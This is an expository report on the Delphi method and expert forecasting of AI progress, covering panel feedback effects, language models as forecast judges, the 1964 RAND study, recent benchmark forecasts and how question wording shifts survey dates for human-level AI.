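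RAND itself published one of the harshest assessments, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which called conventional Delphi unreliable and "scientifically unvalidated". Nine of the 12 favourable studies that Rowe and Wright counted appeared after that, so the method now has more support than it did then. But the studies differ so much in their panels, feedback and number of rounds that, as Rowe and Wright admit, a harsh reader could say they tested different techniques.

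Experiments differ on how many rounds give the most accurate answers. In the RAND experiment with four rounds, answers were most accurate in the second round and then got worse. Brockhoff found in 1975 that accuracy peaked in the third round, and Erffmeyer and colleagues found in 1986 that it rose until the fourth.

### Who moves, and why

Convergence alone can't explain the improvement in a panel's median, because the median changes only if some panelists cross it. If everyone moved exactly to the median, the spread would vanish and the median would stay the same.

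Dalkey's explanation starts from the finding that students who kept their first answer were on average more accurate than those who changed it. Suppose the true answer is 100, three members say 100, and two say 200, so the mean is 140. If the two see this mean and lower their answers to 160 while the others keep theirs, the mean falls to 124. The group gets closer to the truth because the members with worse answers changed them more, even though nobody learned anything about the question.

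Repeated rounds improve a panel's answers only if the more confident experts are also the more knowledgeable ones. In the RAND data, how far people moved depended mostly on how far they were from the median. Their distance from the true answer had a separate but much weaker effect. An expert who is far from the median because she knows something unusual is therefore under almost the same pressure to move as one who is simply wrong. When a group's median was already very accurate, further changes tended to make it worse.

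In *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, Tolon (2005) asked people with a background in mathematics to estimate the areas of irregular shapes, and gave them invented figures as the group's response. Most tended to move toward the false figures, even though they had more than enough expertise to make reasonable estimates themselves. A facilitator who makes a mistake in the summary, or who wants a particular answer, could probably shift a panel in the same way.

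Showing panelists each other's reasons seems to be safer than showing them medians, although the experiments conflict. In 1996 Rowe and Wright compared three groups: one saw only other people's reasons, one saw only means and medians, and one saw nothing before answering again. Accuracy improved most in the group that saw reasons. Its members changed their forecasts less often than the others, but when they did, they tended to move toward the right answer. The other two groups made larger changes that did not tend to improve accuracy.

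A controlled experiment at RAND had found no such benefit. Students whose answers fell outside the middle half of the group wrote down their reasons, and the others saw a summary before the third round. Their medians improved no more than those of a group that saw only statistics. This may be because the students had little to tell each other. A student can explain her guess at how many women served in the marines at the end of the Second World War, but the explanation may tell the others nothing new. The two experiments also differed in who gave reasons, since Rowe and Wright let everybody give them.

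The fourth row of the table above supports this explanation. Giving people a relevant fact reduced the typical error from a factor of 3.6 to 2.2, far more than any median did. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran report in *The Delphi Method, IV* (1970) that the gain from adding a fact was statistically significant, but that telling people their percentile position in the group worked no better than giving them the usual median and quartiles. If this carries over to resolving forecasts, an organiser with a limited budget should fund the briefing before funding a third round.

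A more recent experiment used yes-or-no questions, which are closer to the form of most verdicts. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) asked 252 people to make ten short-term forecasts each. Each participant then saw answers and reasons from 6 to 18 other people, two thirds of whom disagreed with the participant. People changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten. Changes for the worse roughly cancelled out changes for the better, so accuracy did not improve.

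This experiment is not quite a fair test of honest feedback, because everyone saw a majority against them, including those who were right. Most people had started out right on eight of the ten questions, so standing firm was often the correct response. The experiment does suggest that people hold on to a yes or a no more firmly than to a number, perhaps because they cannot move part of the way from yes to no. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude from a wider review that changing one's mind after group deliberation is most likely to be appropriate when the group's members are varied and minority opinions are protected.

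### How much a majority vote can add

A simple calculation shows why panels are attractive for yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose 11 judges each have a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least six of them are, and the probability of that is

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k), summed over k = 6 to 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 11. The sum is about 0.92. Eleven mediocre judges thus make a rather good panel, with 22 percentage points more accuracy than any one of them.

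Larger groups also did better in the RAND almanac data. Dalkey drew groups of different sizes at random from the students' answers, and the average error of the median was still falling at 29 members. But people's errors are more independent in random draws of first-round answers than they would be on a real panel. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* notes that theoretical results on group accuracy usually rely on independent or negatively correlated estimates.

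Judges resolving a forecast may all misread its criterion in the same way. For example, forecasters might predict that an AI system will be "publicly available" by a certain date, meaning that anyone could buy access, while every judge takes it to mean that anyone can download the system. Suppose that shared misreadings lead every judge to the wrong verdict on a quarter of the questions, and that each judge is right 93% of the time on the rest. Each judge is then right about 70% of the time overall. The majority of an eleven-judge panel is almost always right on the questions the judges read correctly and always wrong on the others, so it is right about 75% of the time, and adding a hundred more judges would not improve that. The ten extra judges add five percentage points to a single judge's accuracy, instead of the 22 they would add if the judges' errors were independent.

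Another round would help here only if someone noticed the other reading and explained it. The calculation does not apply if the criterion has no correct reading, because then there is no right answer for a judge to have a 70% chance of finding.

Feedback also changes how much evidence a vote share provides. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand and the 11 independent judges split six to five, five votes on each side cancel out. The one remaining vote gives the verdict a 70% chance of being right. A nine-to-two split leaves seven votes, which raise the chance to 99.7%. In the Othello example, a panel's majority grew from six votes to nine after the first round. If the three judges had switched only because they saw that they were outnumbered, they would have added no evidence, and the verdict would still have had a 70% chance of being right.

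In that example they had learned a fact, which is a better reason to switch, though three people who rely on the same fact do not independently confirm it. The verdict was yes in both rounds. Under majority rule, a second round can overturn a verdict only if members of the majority leave it, since people who join the majority only raise its vote share. Projects that use Delphi for verdicts should therefore publish the first-round vote as well as the last.

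### Language models as judges and panellists

Language models make it inexpensive to have several judges for every question. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used them to resolve 1,499 forecasting questions about events in late 2025. Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro each searched the web and gave an answer. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie. The agents voted once, on past events, without the feedback rounds of a Delphi.

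A human expert then resolved 100 of the questions, chosen at random, and found four errors. The system had marked one yes as no and one no as yes, and it had answered two questions that it should have annulled because the sources named in the criterion did not have the data. Bosse and colleagues estimated the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with help from AI, so the system saves considerable time.

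The agents' mistakes appear correlated. The two with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the third, whose instructions differed, on about 100. If they had erred independently, these rates would imply that two of the three were wrong together on roughly one question in 400, but the expert found errors on four in 100. The sample is small, and the tie-breaker may have caused some of the errors, but the Gemini agents clearly shared a tendency to accept search results without checking whether the criterion allowed the source. On their own, they would not have annulled any questions. A panel with more varied instructions or a mixture of models might work better than one with extra copies of the same agent.

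The 4.9% applies to clear questions. The system generated 14,073 questions and kept about a tenth, after other agents checked that each of these was unambiguous and that an agent could resolve it. Most questions that need a resolution council would have failed those checks.

Other researchers have put language models on expert panels. In Speed and Metwally (2025), *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 95% of the conclusions in six published statements of expert consensus, on subjects such as insomnia and concussion. The sources included Delphi studies, a single-round panel and clinical guidelines. The model could consult only public evidence from before each panel began its work or, for some sources, before publication, but its training data may have included the published conclusions. In a further test, it rated 20 statements about insomnia alongside six newly recruited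 clinicians, and its answers agreed in direction with theirs 95% of the time. Both figures measure agreement with experts, who may themselves be wrong.

In *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, Bertolotti and Mari (2025) ran a five-round Delphi on the future of generative AI, using one small model, GPT-4o mini, to simulate both the facilitator and all the experts. Each simulated expert had a randomly chosen nationality, education and career. Bertolotti and Mari argue that such a panel avoids fatigue, dropouts and the influence of strong personalities. But every panellist also has the same training data and the same gaps in knowledge, and the assigned biographies can't remove those gaps. They repeated the exercise three times to test whether the results were consistent, but they report no error rate for the forecasts.

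## How accurate expert panels have been about AI

Expert panels have made large errors about AI in both directions. In a 1964 RAND study, panels predicted that several AI milestones would arrive decades earlier than they did. Forecasters in the 2020s have mostly made the opposite error, expecting AI systems' test scores to rise more slowly than they did. The 1964 study was a full four-round Delphi, but its panels only made forecasts and did not judge whether any came true. The recent projects collected forecasts in other ways, and anyone can check the forecasts discussed here by looking up a score, without a panel.

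### The RAND study of 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes the project that made the Delphi method widely known. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 returned at least one questionnaire. Of these, 42 were RAND staff or consultants, and the other 40 included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Most of the group were engineers, physical scientists, mathematicians or economists. The list of professions does not include AI, which had been a named field for less than ten years.

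Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. In the first, the automation panel suggested developments to expect over the next 50 years. In the second, each member divided the probability of each development among several periods, and Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which that member gave it a 50% chance of having happened. The median of those years was the panel's forecast. In the later rounds, the members saw how far they agreed and read the reasons some of them had given for unusual dates.

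Gordon and Helmer list the automation forecasts in order of median date and discuss some of the dates separately, so readers can use the dates of nearby items to estimate roughly when the panel expected a given one. The table lists the forecasts most closely related to AI and the decade in which each came true on a lenient and on a strict reading.

| Forecast | Median date | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
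|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic language translator with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | 1970s: the European Commission began using a translation program | Late 2010s: neural networks made most translations grammatical |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–1990 | 1970s: MYCIN, a Stanford program, diagnosed blood infections | 2020s: chatbots could discuss almost any symptom |
| Widespread robots for refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection | 1979–1990 | 2000s: robot vacuum cleaners sold in large numbers | Not yet |
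| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Mid-2020s | Open, since the test questions may have been in the training data |
| Automated highways and adaptive car autopilots | 1990–2010 | 1990s: cars could keep their distance from the car ahead | Not yet: driverless taxis carry passengers, but on ordinary roads |

The panel did fairly well on the lenient readings, except on the IQ item, but on the strict readings every forecast came true late or has not come true. Read strictly, translation took about 50 years instead of the 10 to 15 that the panel expected. It is hard to choose between the readings now because the items have so little detail. The phrase "correct grammar" does suggest that the panel wanted more than the clumsy output of the 1970s. The science panel forecast "automated language translators" without that condition and dated them a few years earlier, between 1971 and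 1975.

The highway item has the same fault as the bundled topics in the Japanese surveys, because it combines two different inventions, a car that drives itself and a road that guides cars. Only the car is in everyday use, so a committee using the Japanese rules would probably call the item "partly realised".

The automation panel did much better on looking up information. It expected computers to search legal information between 1974 and 1979, and the Lexis database opened to American lawyers in 1973. It expected direct links between shops and banks in the same period, and card companies were building them by then. These systems needed money and a technique that engineers already had, whereas nobody in 1964 knew how to make a computer translate well. The panel gave all of them dates within about five years of one another, so it seems not to have recognized how much harder translation was.

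RAND's own assessment of the study is more favorable. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, counts language translators, artificial organs and oral contraception among the study's successes. That is fair if a forecast only has to come true eventually, but Mullins's analysts required roughly the right date and judged the study much more harshly. The clear misses Bauman lists include control of gravity and a world population of 8 billion, which the panel expected around 2100 but the world had almost reached by 2020.

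Gordon and Helmer thought that many of their questions, perhaps most, were ambiguous, and they regretted asking for a single date for things that happen gradually. One respondent complained that two people who agreed on every aspect of technology might give opposite answers because they had read a question differently. If so, part of the spread in the panel's answers came from different readings of the questions rather than disagreement about the future, and a judge today can't tell which reading a respondent had in mind when giving a date.

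### How sure the panel was

A median date alone is a weak prediction, because it leaves a 50% chance that the event happens later. But Gordon and Helmer also asked the science, automation and space panels for the year by which they were 90% confident an event would have happened. For events with a median no later than 2000, this year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the median. If the translator followed that pattern, the panel was 90% confident of having it by some date between 1982 and 1991. The median for the machine with a high IQ was 26 years ahead, so the same ratio gives about 2011.

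Both dates passed without a machine that met the strict criterion. A panel that is 90% confident should be wrong one time in ten, so two misses don't prove that it was overconfident. The misses also share a cause, because neither task could be done until programs could handle ordinary language. Missing a 90% date is still worse than missing a median date, because even a planner who allowed for the panel's stated doubts would have expected the machines too early.

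The panels looked more certain after repeated rounds because their ranges of answers narrowed. Gordon and Helmer compared the initial and final quartile ranges for questions they asked more than once, and the typical final range was five eighths as wide as the original. The automation panel converged least, to 0.73 of the original width, compared with 0.60 to 0.63 for the science, space and weapons panels. These ratios exclude some questions that Gordon and Helmer dropped after very divergent answers, so they probably overstate how readily the experts would have agreed across all the questions.

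The experts still disagreed on some questions after the final round. Two panels estimated when brain and computer would achieve "symbiosis", meaning a direct connection that extends a person's intelligence. The automation panel's median was 2010, with a quartile range of 1985 to 2600. The science panel's median was 2020, with a range of 1990 to "never". Experimental implants now let some paralysed people move a cursor by thought, which may or may not count as extending intelligence. Ranges this wide are of little use to a planner, but they reflected the experts' knowledge more accurately than the narrow ones did.

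### The machine with an IQ above 150

The wording of the best-known AI forecast in the study changed twice while the panel was answering it. The automation panel first considered when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth. The upper quartile of the answers was "never", so about a quarter of the members did not expect it to happen. The science panel considered almost the same phrase and agreed that the event was decades away, if it ever came.

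In the third questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer replaced the phrase with a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". About one person in 2,300 scores that high on the usual scale, which has a standard deviation of 15. The median answer was 1995, with a quartile range from 1985 to 2025. For the fourth questionnaire, they added that "comprehend" referred only to behaviour, meaning that the machine had to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartile range shrank to 1984–2000.

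Gordon and Helmer offered this as an example of what clearer wording can do, but two other things also changed between the rounds, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

One was the feedback in the last questionnaire, which included a minority's argument that the machine would arrive within 20 years because general pattern recognition would be solved by then. A Delphi is supposed to circulate reasons like this, but this one was wrong by about three decades, since computers recognised everyday objects in photographs poorly until the 2010s.

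The panel's membership also changed between rounds. The automation panel returned 10 questionnaires in each of the first two rounds, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth. Judging from the participation figures, 26 people appear to have taken part, of whom four answered all four questionnaires and 11 answered only one. Suppose 15 people answer a question and four newcomers then join them, all with early dates. The median moves from the eighth-earliest of the original 15 dates to the sixth-earliest, even though nobody has changed their mind. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that the unstable membership was a fault, but they thought it mainly made it harder for the panel to converge.

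The wording probably accounted for most of the first change. A score on a printed test is a much smaller achievement than becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, so people who thought the larger event impossible could still give a date for the smaller one. But the move from 1995 to 1990 could have come from the added explanation, the minority's argument or the new members.

Today's strongest AI models very probably meet the final criterion. They read printed English and diagrams, and they solve problems far harder than those on an IQ test. A formal judge would still have to choose a test, set a time limit, and allow for the possibility that a model had seen the questions in training, but none of these decisions would make 1990 the correct date. A reasonable guess is that a machine first met the criterion in the mid-2020s, about 35 years after the panel's median.

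If that guess is right, the last round made the forecast worse. The third-round range reached 2025 and just about included the right answer, but the final range ended in 2000, 25 years too early. Gordon and Helmer found that a quartile range in their study was usually about as wide as the event was distant. That would be 26 years for an event 26 years away, but the panel's final range was only 16 years wide. An organisation that read only the final report would have seen unusually strong agreement on a date that was badly wrong.

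### A Delphi among AI researchers

By the early 1970s there were enough AI researchers to form their own panel. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), from Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute, listed products that might result from progress in AI. They then ran a Delphi in which AI experts estimated dates for the products and judged how possible and how desirable their uses were. This panel, too, made forecasts but did not resolve any.

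Firschein and colleagues improved on the 1964 design by asking for two dates, one for a prototype and one for a commercial product. MYCIN, for example, worked in the laboratory in the 1970s, but hospitals never adopted it for routine use. A forecast of "automated interpretation of medical symptoms" can therefore be right about the prototype and wrong by decades about the product, and a single date doesn't show which one the expert meant. The Othello forecast had much the same problem.

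The study came at the end of the field's most optimistic period. In a review of past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) dates the peak of AI hype to 1956–1973, though he thinks people often exaggerate how much hype the famous predictions of the time imply. Firschein and colleagues fit that milder picture. They described machines as still remote from the complexity of human thought, which is not how people write when they expect human-level AI within a few years.

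### Recent forecasts that were too low

Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute has collected AI forecasts with clear criteria and fairly near deadlines, some of which have now passed. The institute compares subject experts with superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Both groups have tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve on tests.

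The oldest of these forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which participants discussed questions in teams and could revise their answers. They exchanged reasons as in a Delphi, but the tournament was a competition to make forecasts. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, a September 2025 paper found that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects) and QuaLITY (understanding of long texts). The superforecasters underestimated it despite their track records in other subjects.

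The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It mostly asks new questions in each wave, so its members do not go through Delphi rounds. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panel members forecast the best score any AI system would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

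This result is less surprising than it sounds. One reader of the institute's post commented that the test set contained 15 problems. Four models had solved one each when the panel answered, and GPT-5.2 then solved five. The median forecast for 2026 was equivalent to two problems, so it was off by three. The reader also noted that the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number solved by at least one AI. That is a good reason not to infer a leap in general ability, but the question was about the best single system, so the median forecast was still wrong.

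A quarter of the superforecasters predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030, far above the median. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to find out which panel members are most accurate on such questions and what those members believe about other topics. This is a sensible plan, but with only one short test it would be easy to mistake habitual optimists for good forecasters.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*: the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, in terms of how long a skilled person would need. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which a panel forecast the longest horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median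 expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

With the Mythos result in early May, most of the growth that the experts had forecast through December had occurred in under three weeks. Their median forecast, a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, implies a doubling about every seven months. METR had estimated the same rate in early 2025 from the previous six years, so the experts may have just continued the published trend. But even at that rate, growth from the Mythos result would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of December, about twice the median forecast. Although this is an extrapolation, the forecast was very probably too low.

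The experts' answers were also inconsistent with each other. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, but at the pace implied by their own forecast for 2026, models would get there in the second half of 2027. Perhaps they expected progress to slow, or perhaps few of them worked out what one answer implied for the other, since a survey without feedback doesn't prompt anyone to compare the two. The superforecasters' median of 2028 was closer to consistent. If the horizon doubles every seven months from the Mythos result, it will reach eight hours in early 2027.

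### A proof, a prize or a judgement

A much more famous milestone can be harder to score than a benchmark, which at least produces a number. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for solving each. One is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Suppose a mathematician and an AI system together produce a proof of one of these problems late in 2026, and a computer checks every step.

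The same forecast can score well or badly depending on the criterion used to judge it. For example, a forecaster in 2025 might have given a 5% chance that AI would "solve a Millennium Prize Problem" by the end of 2027. If the criterion is a correct proof, the event has happened and the forecast was poor. Its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, is (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If the criterion is the award of the prize, the event cannot happen by then, because the institute's rules require publication and at least two more years in which mathematicians can find mistakes. The Brier score will then be (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025, which is almost perfect.

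Someone would have to judge whether a result meets a criterion that requires AI to have done the solving. If a mathematician chose the approach and an AI system worked out most of the proof, the result clearly satisfies "AI substantially helps to solve". It may not satisfy "AI solves without human help", and a panel would have to decide how much guidance that criterion allows. Checking the proof would not settle this, because the dispute would be about who did the work.

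### Forecasts for 2040 and 2100

This record supports opposite corrections to a panel's forecast for 2040. The strict reading of the 1964 study suggests moving the dates decades later, while the recent benchmarks suggest moving them earlier. The two sets of forecasts differ in almost every way that might explain the contradiction. The RAND panel made forecasts 10 to 50 years ahead about abilities that nobody knew how to build, while the recent panels made forecasts months or a few years ahead about tests on which AI systems already had some success.

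Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. The recent misses provide less evidence about calibration than their number suggests, because they all followed from the unexpectedly fast improvement of large language models. Someone who underestimated that improvement in 2022 would have forecast too low on mathematics, general knowledge and reading, so the three misses amount to little more than one observation. A forecaster's record on AI needs to include periods when progress sped up and periods when it slowed down, but the forecasts scored since 2022 cover only a period when it sped up.

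An expert who misjudges a test score also won't necessarily misjudge when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. Companies can aim at a well-known test, and its questions can leak into training data. An expert may therefore greatly underestimate benchmark scores but be about right on when AI will do most economically valuable work. The IQ item illustrates the risk of relying on a test, since a machine can pass the one the panel settled on while people still argue about the larger event it replaced.

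Long-range forecasts have shifted considerably in response to recent progress. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two large surveys of experts conducted a year apart. The change was smaller in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Updating after a surprise is reasonable, but a median that can move 13 years in one year is not precise to within a few years, however closely the experts' answers agree.

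Publishing a forecast can also change how accurate it is. One of the 1964 panellists objected that some answers might be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. Gordon and Helmer doubted that their study would change history, but answered the objection with a short argument. Let f(x) be the chance that an event happens after a panel publicly announces its probability as x. The announcement is consistent if f(x) = x. If f has no sudden jumps, at least one such x exists, so a panel can in principle account for the effect of its own announcement.

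Almost everyone on the automation panel considered mass unemployment from automation a very serious problem. If governments respond to warnings, the chance of mass unemployment might be f(x) = 0.6 − 0.5x, where x is the probability the panel announces. A panel that ignores this response and announces 60% lowers the chance to 30%, and its forecast will later look too pessimistic. The consistent announcement is 40%, which results in a 40% chance. If the panel doesn't account for the response, a useful warning and a bad forecast look the same in the record.

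When publishing a higher forecast makes the event more likely, there may be several forecasts that would each match the resulting probability. For example, if investors fund AGI research heavily only when experts call AGI likely, forecasts of 10% and 80% could each turn out to be well calibrated. The outcome would then depend partly on which one the panel published, and a later check of its accuracy could not show that the other would have been wrong.

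## How the criterion changes the forecast date

Experts' dates for human-level AI can move by decades when a few words of the question change. In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and randomly assigned them different versions of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The survey collected forecasts in a single round without feedback, so it was not a Delphi study, and it did not involve judging whether any forecasts had come true.

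### All tasks or all occupations

For 1,714 of the researchers, the event was *high-level machine intelligence*, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". For 774, it was *full automation of labor*, which exists when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both versions included instructions to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

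Read literally, these definitions put the two events in the opposite order. An occupation is a complicated task or a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come first or at the same time. Grace (2017) pointed this out in *Some survey results!* after the survey's first wave in 2016, when the median probability given for 20 years ahead was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations.

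The published dates are calculated from the respondents' answers. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the event reached a stated probability, and the other half gave its probability within a stated number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers from 2023.

| Median answer, 2023 | All tasks | All occupations |
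|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The gap appears in every row, but its exact size depends on how the dates are calculated. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. People who gave probabilities for full automation considered years no later than 2073, 50 years ahead. Their median probability for 2073 was 10%, so their contribution to the 2116 date is an extrapolation.

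The researchers were also sharply divided about occupations. Adamczewski found that their fitted probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. An average of 50% would then mainly reflect how many researchers are in each cluster, and few of them may believe the probability is close to 50%. The answers about all tasks were not split this way.

Adamczewski found that people report the 2047 date far more often than the 2116 one. He suggests combining the answers to the two versions of the question, which gives 2073 with his preferred method. A combined date stops people from picking the one they like, but it isn't a forecast for either question. Publishing both dates seems better.

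Earlier surveys also found this gap. In 2022 the dates were 2060 and 2164, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a 2016 forecast that full automation was 122 years away. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, and the full title of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the questions stay almost identical from wave to wave. This helps track changes in opinion, but it can't explain the gap, because each wave repeats the same comparison.

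### What else differed between the versions

Besides using a different definition, the version about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while the version about occupations did not. Expecting a disruption, such as a war, is unlikely to be the main reason researchers gave later dates for occupations. When Adamczewski applied the original method, the average probability of full automation of occupations reached 20% in 2051, by which time the average for all tasks was just over 50%. If the two versions describe the same event and differ only in the assumption about disruption, the chance of avoiding a disruption until 2051 is at most 0.20/0.50, or 40%. Researchers would therefore have to think a major disruption to science by then was at least 60% likely.

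The two groups also answered different questions beforehand. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, one group estimated dates for four specific occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. This probably made them think of jobs that are hard to automate. The other group first estimated dates for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry.

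Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may have thought about physical work only when they read "occupations", or taken full automation to mean that employers had adopted the machines. The mistake about adoption is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues describe the survey's full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question told respondents to ignore adoption. (Language models did most of the drafting of that report, so it is imperfect evidence of how people read the question.)

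### The same event in a different answer format

The format of a question can change the forecast date a lot, even when the event stays the same. In the 2023 survey, researchers asked to give a year for each probability put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for each year put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, and they weight the two equally.

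The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect among the public. When 912 college graduates gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample answered in the form "1 in X", and the median was 1 in 15 million. Bouchard (2025) points out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the answers differ by a factor of 750,000.

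The answer format, not the criterion, produced this difference. The same facts would settle both versions of the question about extinction by 2100. By contrast, a judge who thinks an occupation is more than its tasks could decide that machines can do every task but that some occupation still needs people.

The follow-up also changed two things at once by asking for odds and showing people ten examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning. The examples may have lowered the answers, or the percentage format may have kept the earlier answers high, since people rarely think in small fractions of a percent. Researchers could separate these effects by showing the examples to some people who answer in percentages and withholding them from some who answer in odds. The institute also didn't try the odds format on its experts or superforecasters, whose medians were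 6% and 1%. Their answers would probably have changed less than the public's, but nobody knows how much less.

Connacher Murphy, who works at the institute, replied to Bouchard that this is a problem of measuring very low probabilities, separate from how a question is phrased. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how likely the public thinks extinction is.

### Different events or no settled forecast

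The 69-year gap has two broad explanations. Researchers may have read the two wordings as describing different events and had a considered date for each. Or they may have had no settled forecast and formed one from whatever came to mind when they read the question.

The format effects suggest that people improvise. Someone with a settled forecast would give consistent answers in years and in probabilities, but the researchers' dates differed by a factor of two. Another survey also suggests that researchers pay little attention to the exact threshold. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked 296 researchers when machines would be able to do "almost all" economically relevant tasks. The 50% date was 2060, compared with 2061 for every task in the 2016 survey. "Almost all" should be easier to reach,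 since the last few tasks may take longest. However, a change in opinion during the three years between the surveys could have hidden the effect of the wording.

In 2023, researchers expected machines to do every task by 2047, but they didn't expect machines to solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until 2050. These dates don't fit together well, even considering that mostly different people answered the two questions and that some may have thought doing better than human workers doesn't require solving what no human has solved.

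The split over occupations is better evidence that people had different events in mind. Some researchers may have estimated when machines could do the work and others when human jobs would disappear, which would produce two clusters. A real disagreement about the future could also produce them.

A few fairly cheap experiments could tell the explanations apart:

- Show the same people both definitions side by side. Those who see different events should keep the gap and be able to say what machines will still be unable to do in the meantime. Those who were improvising should mostly close it.
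- Swap the lead-ins, so that some people date the four occupations before answering about all tasks. If the later dates follow the lead-in, the definition is not the main cause.
- Ask whether full automation would have arrived if machines could do every job but employers still preferred people. If the gap shrinks among those who correctly say yes, misreading caused part of it.

AI Impacts already has test respondents think aloud as they answer, which would help with all three. Both explanations are probably partly right, but improvising seems better supported so far because it also explains the format effects. Clearer definitions would still not remove all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

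### Metaculus's lists of tests

Another way to keep forecasters from using their own definitions is to name the tests a system must pass. Metaculus has two such questions from 2020, its own *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and a harder one by Barnett (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Forecasters can update their answers at any time, without Delphi rounds. The dates below are from the second half of 2026.

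| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test (passing for human in conversation) of the kind set for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that need everyday knowledge | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on MMLU |
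| Problem solving | 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 90% of interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark |
| Action | All 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, after less than 100 hours of play | Assembly of a complex model car by robot |
| Median date | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Quartile range | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

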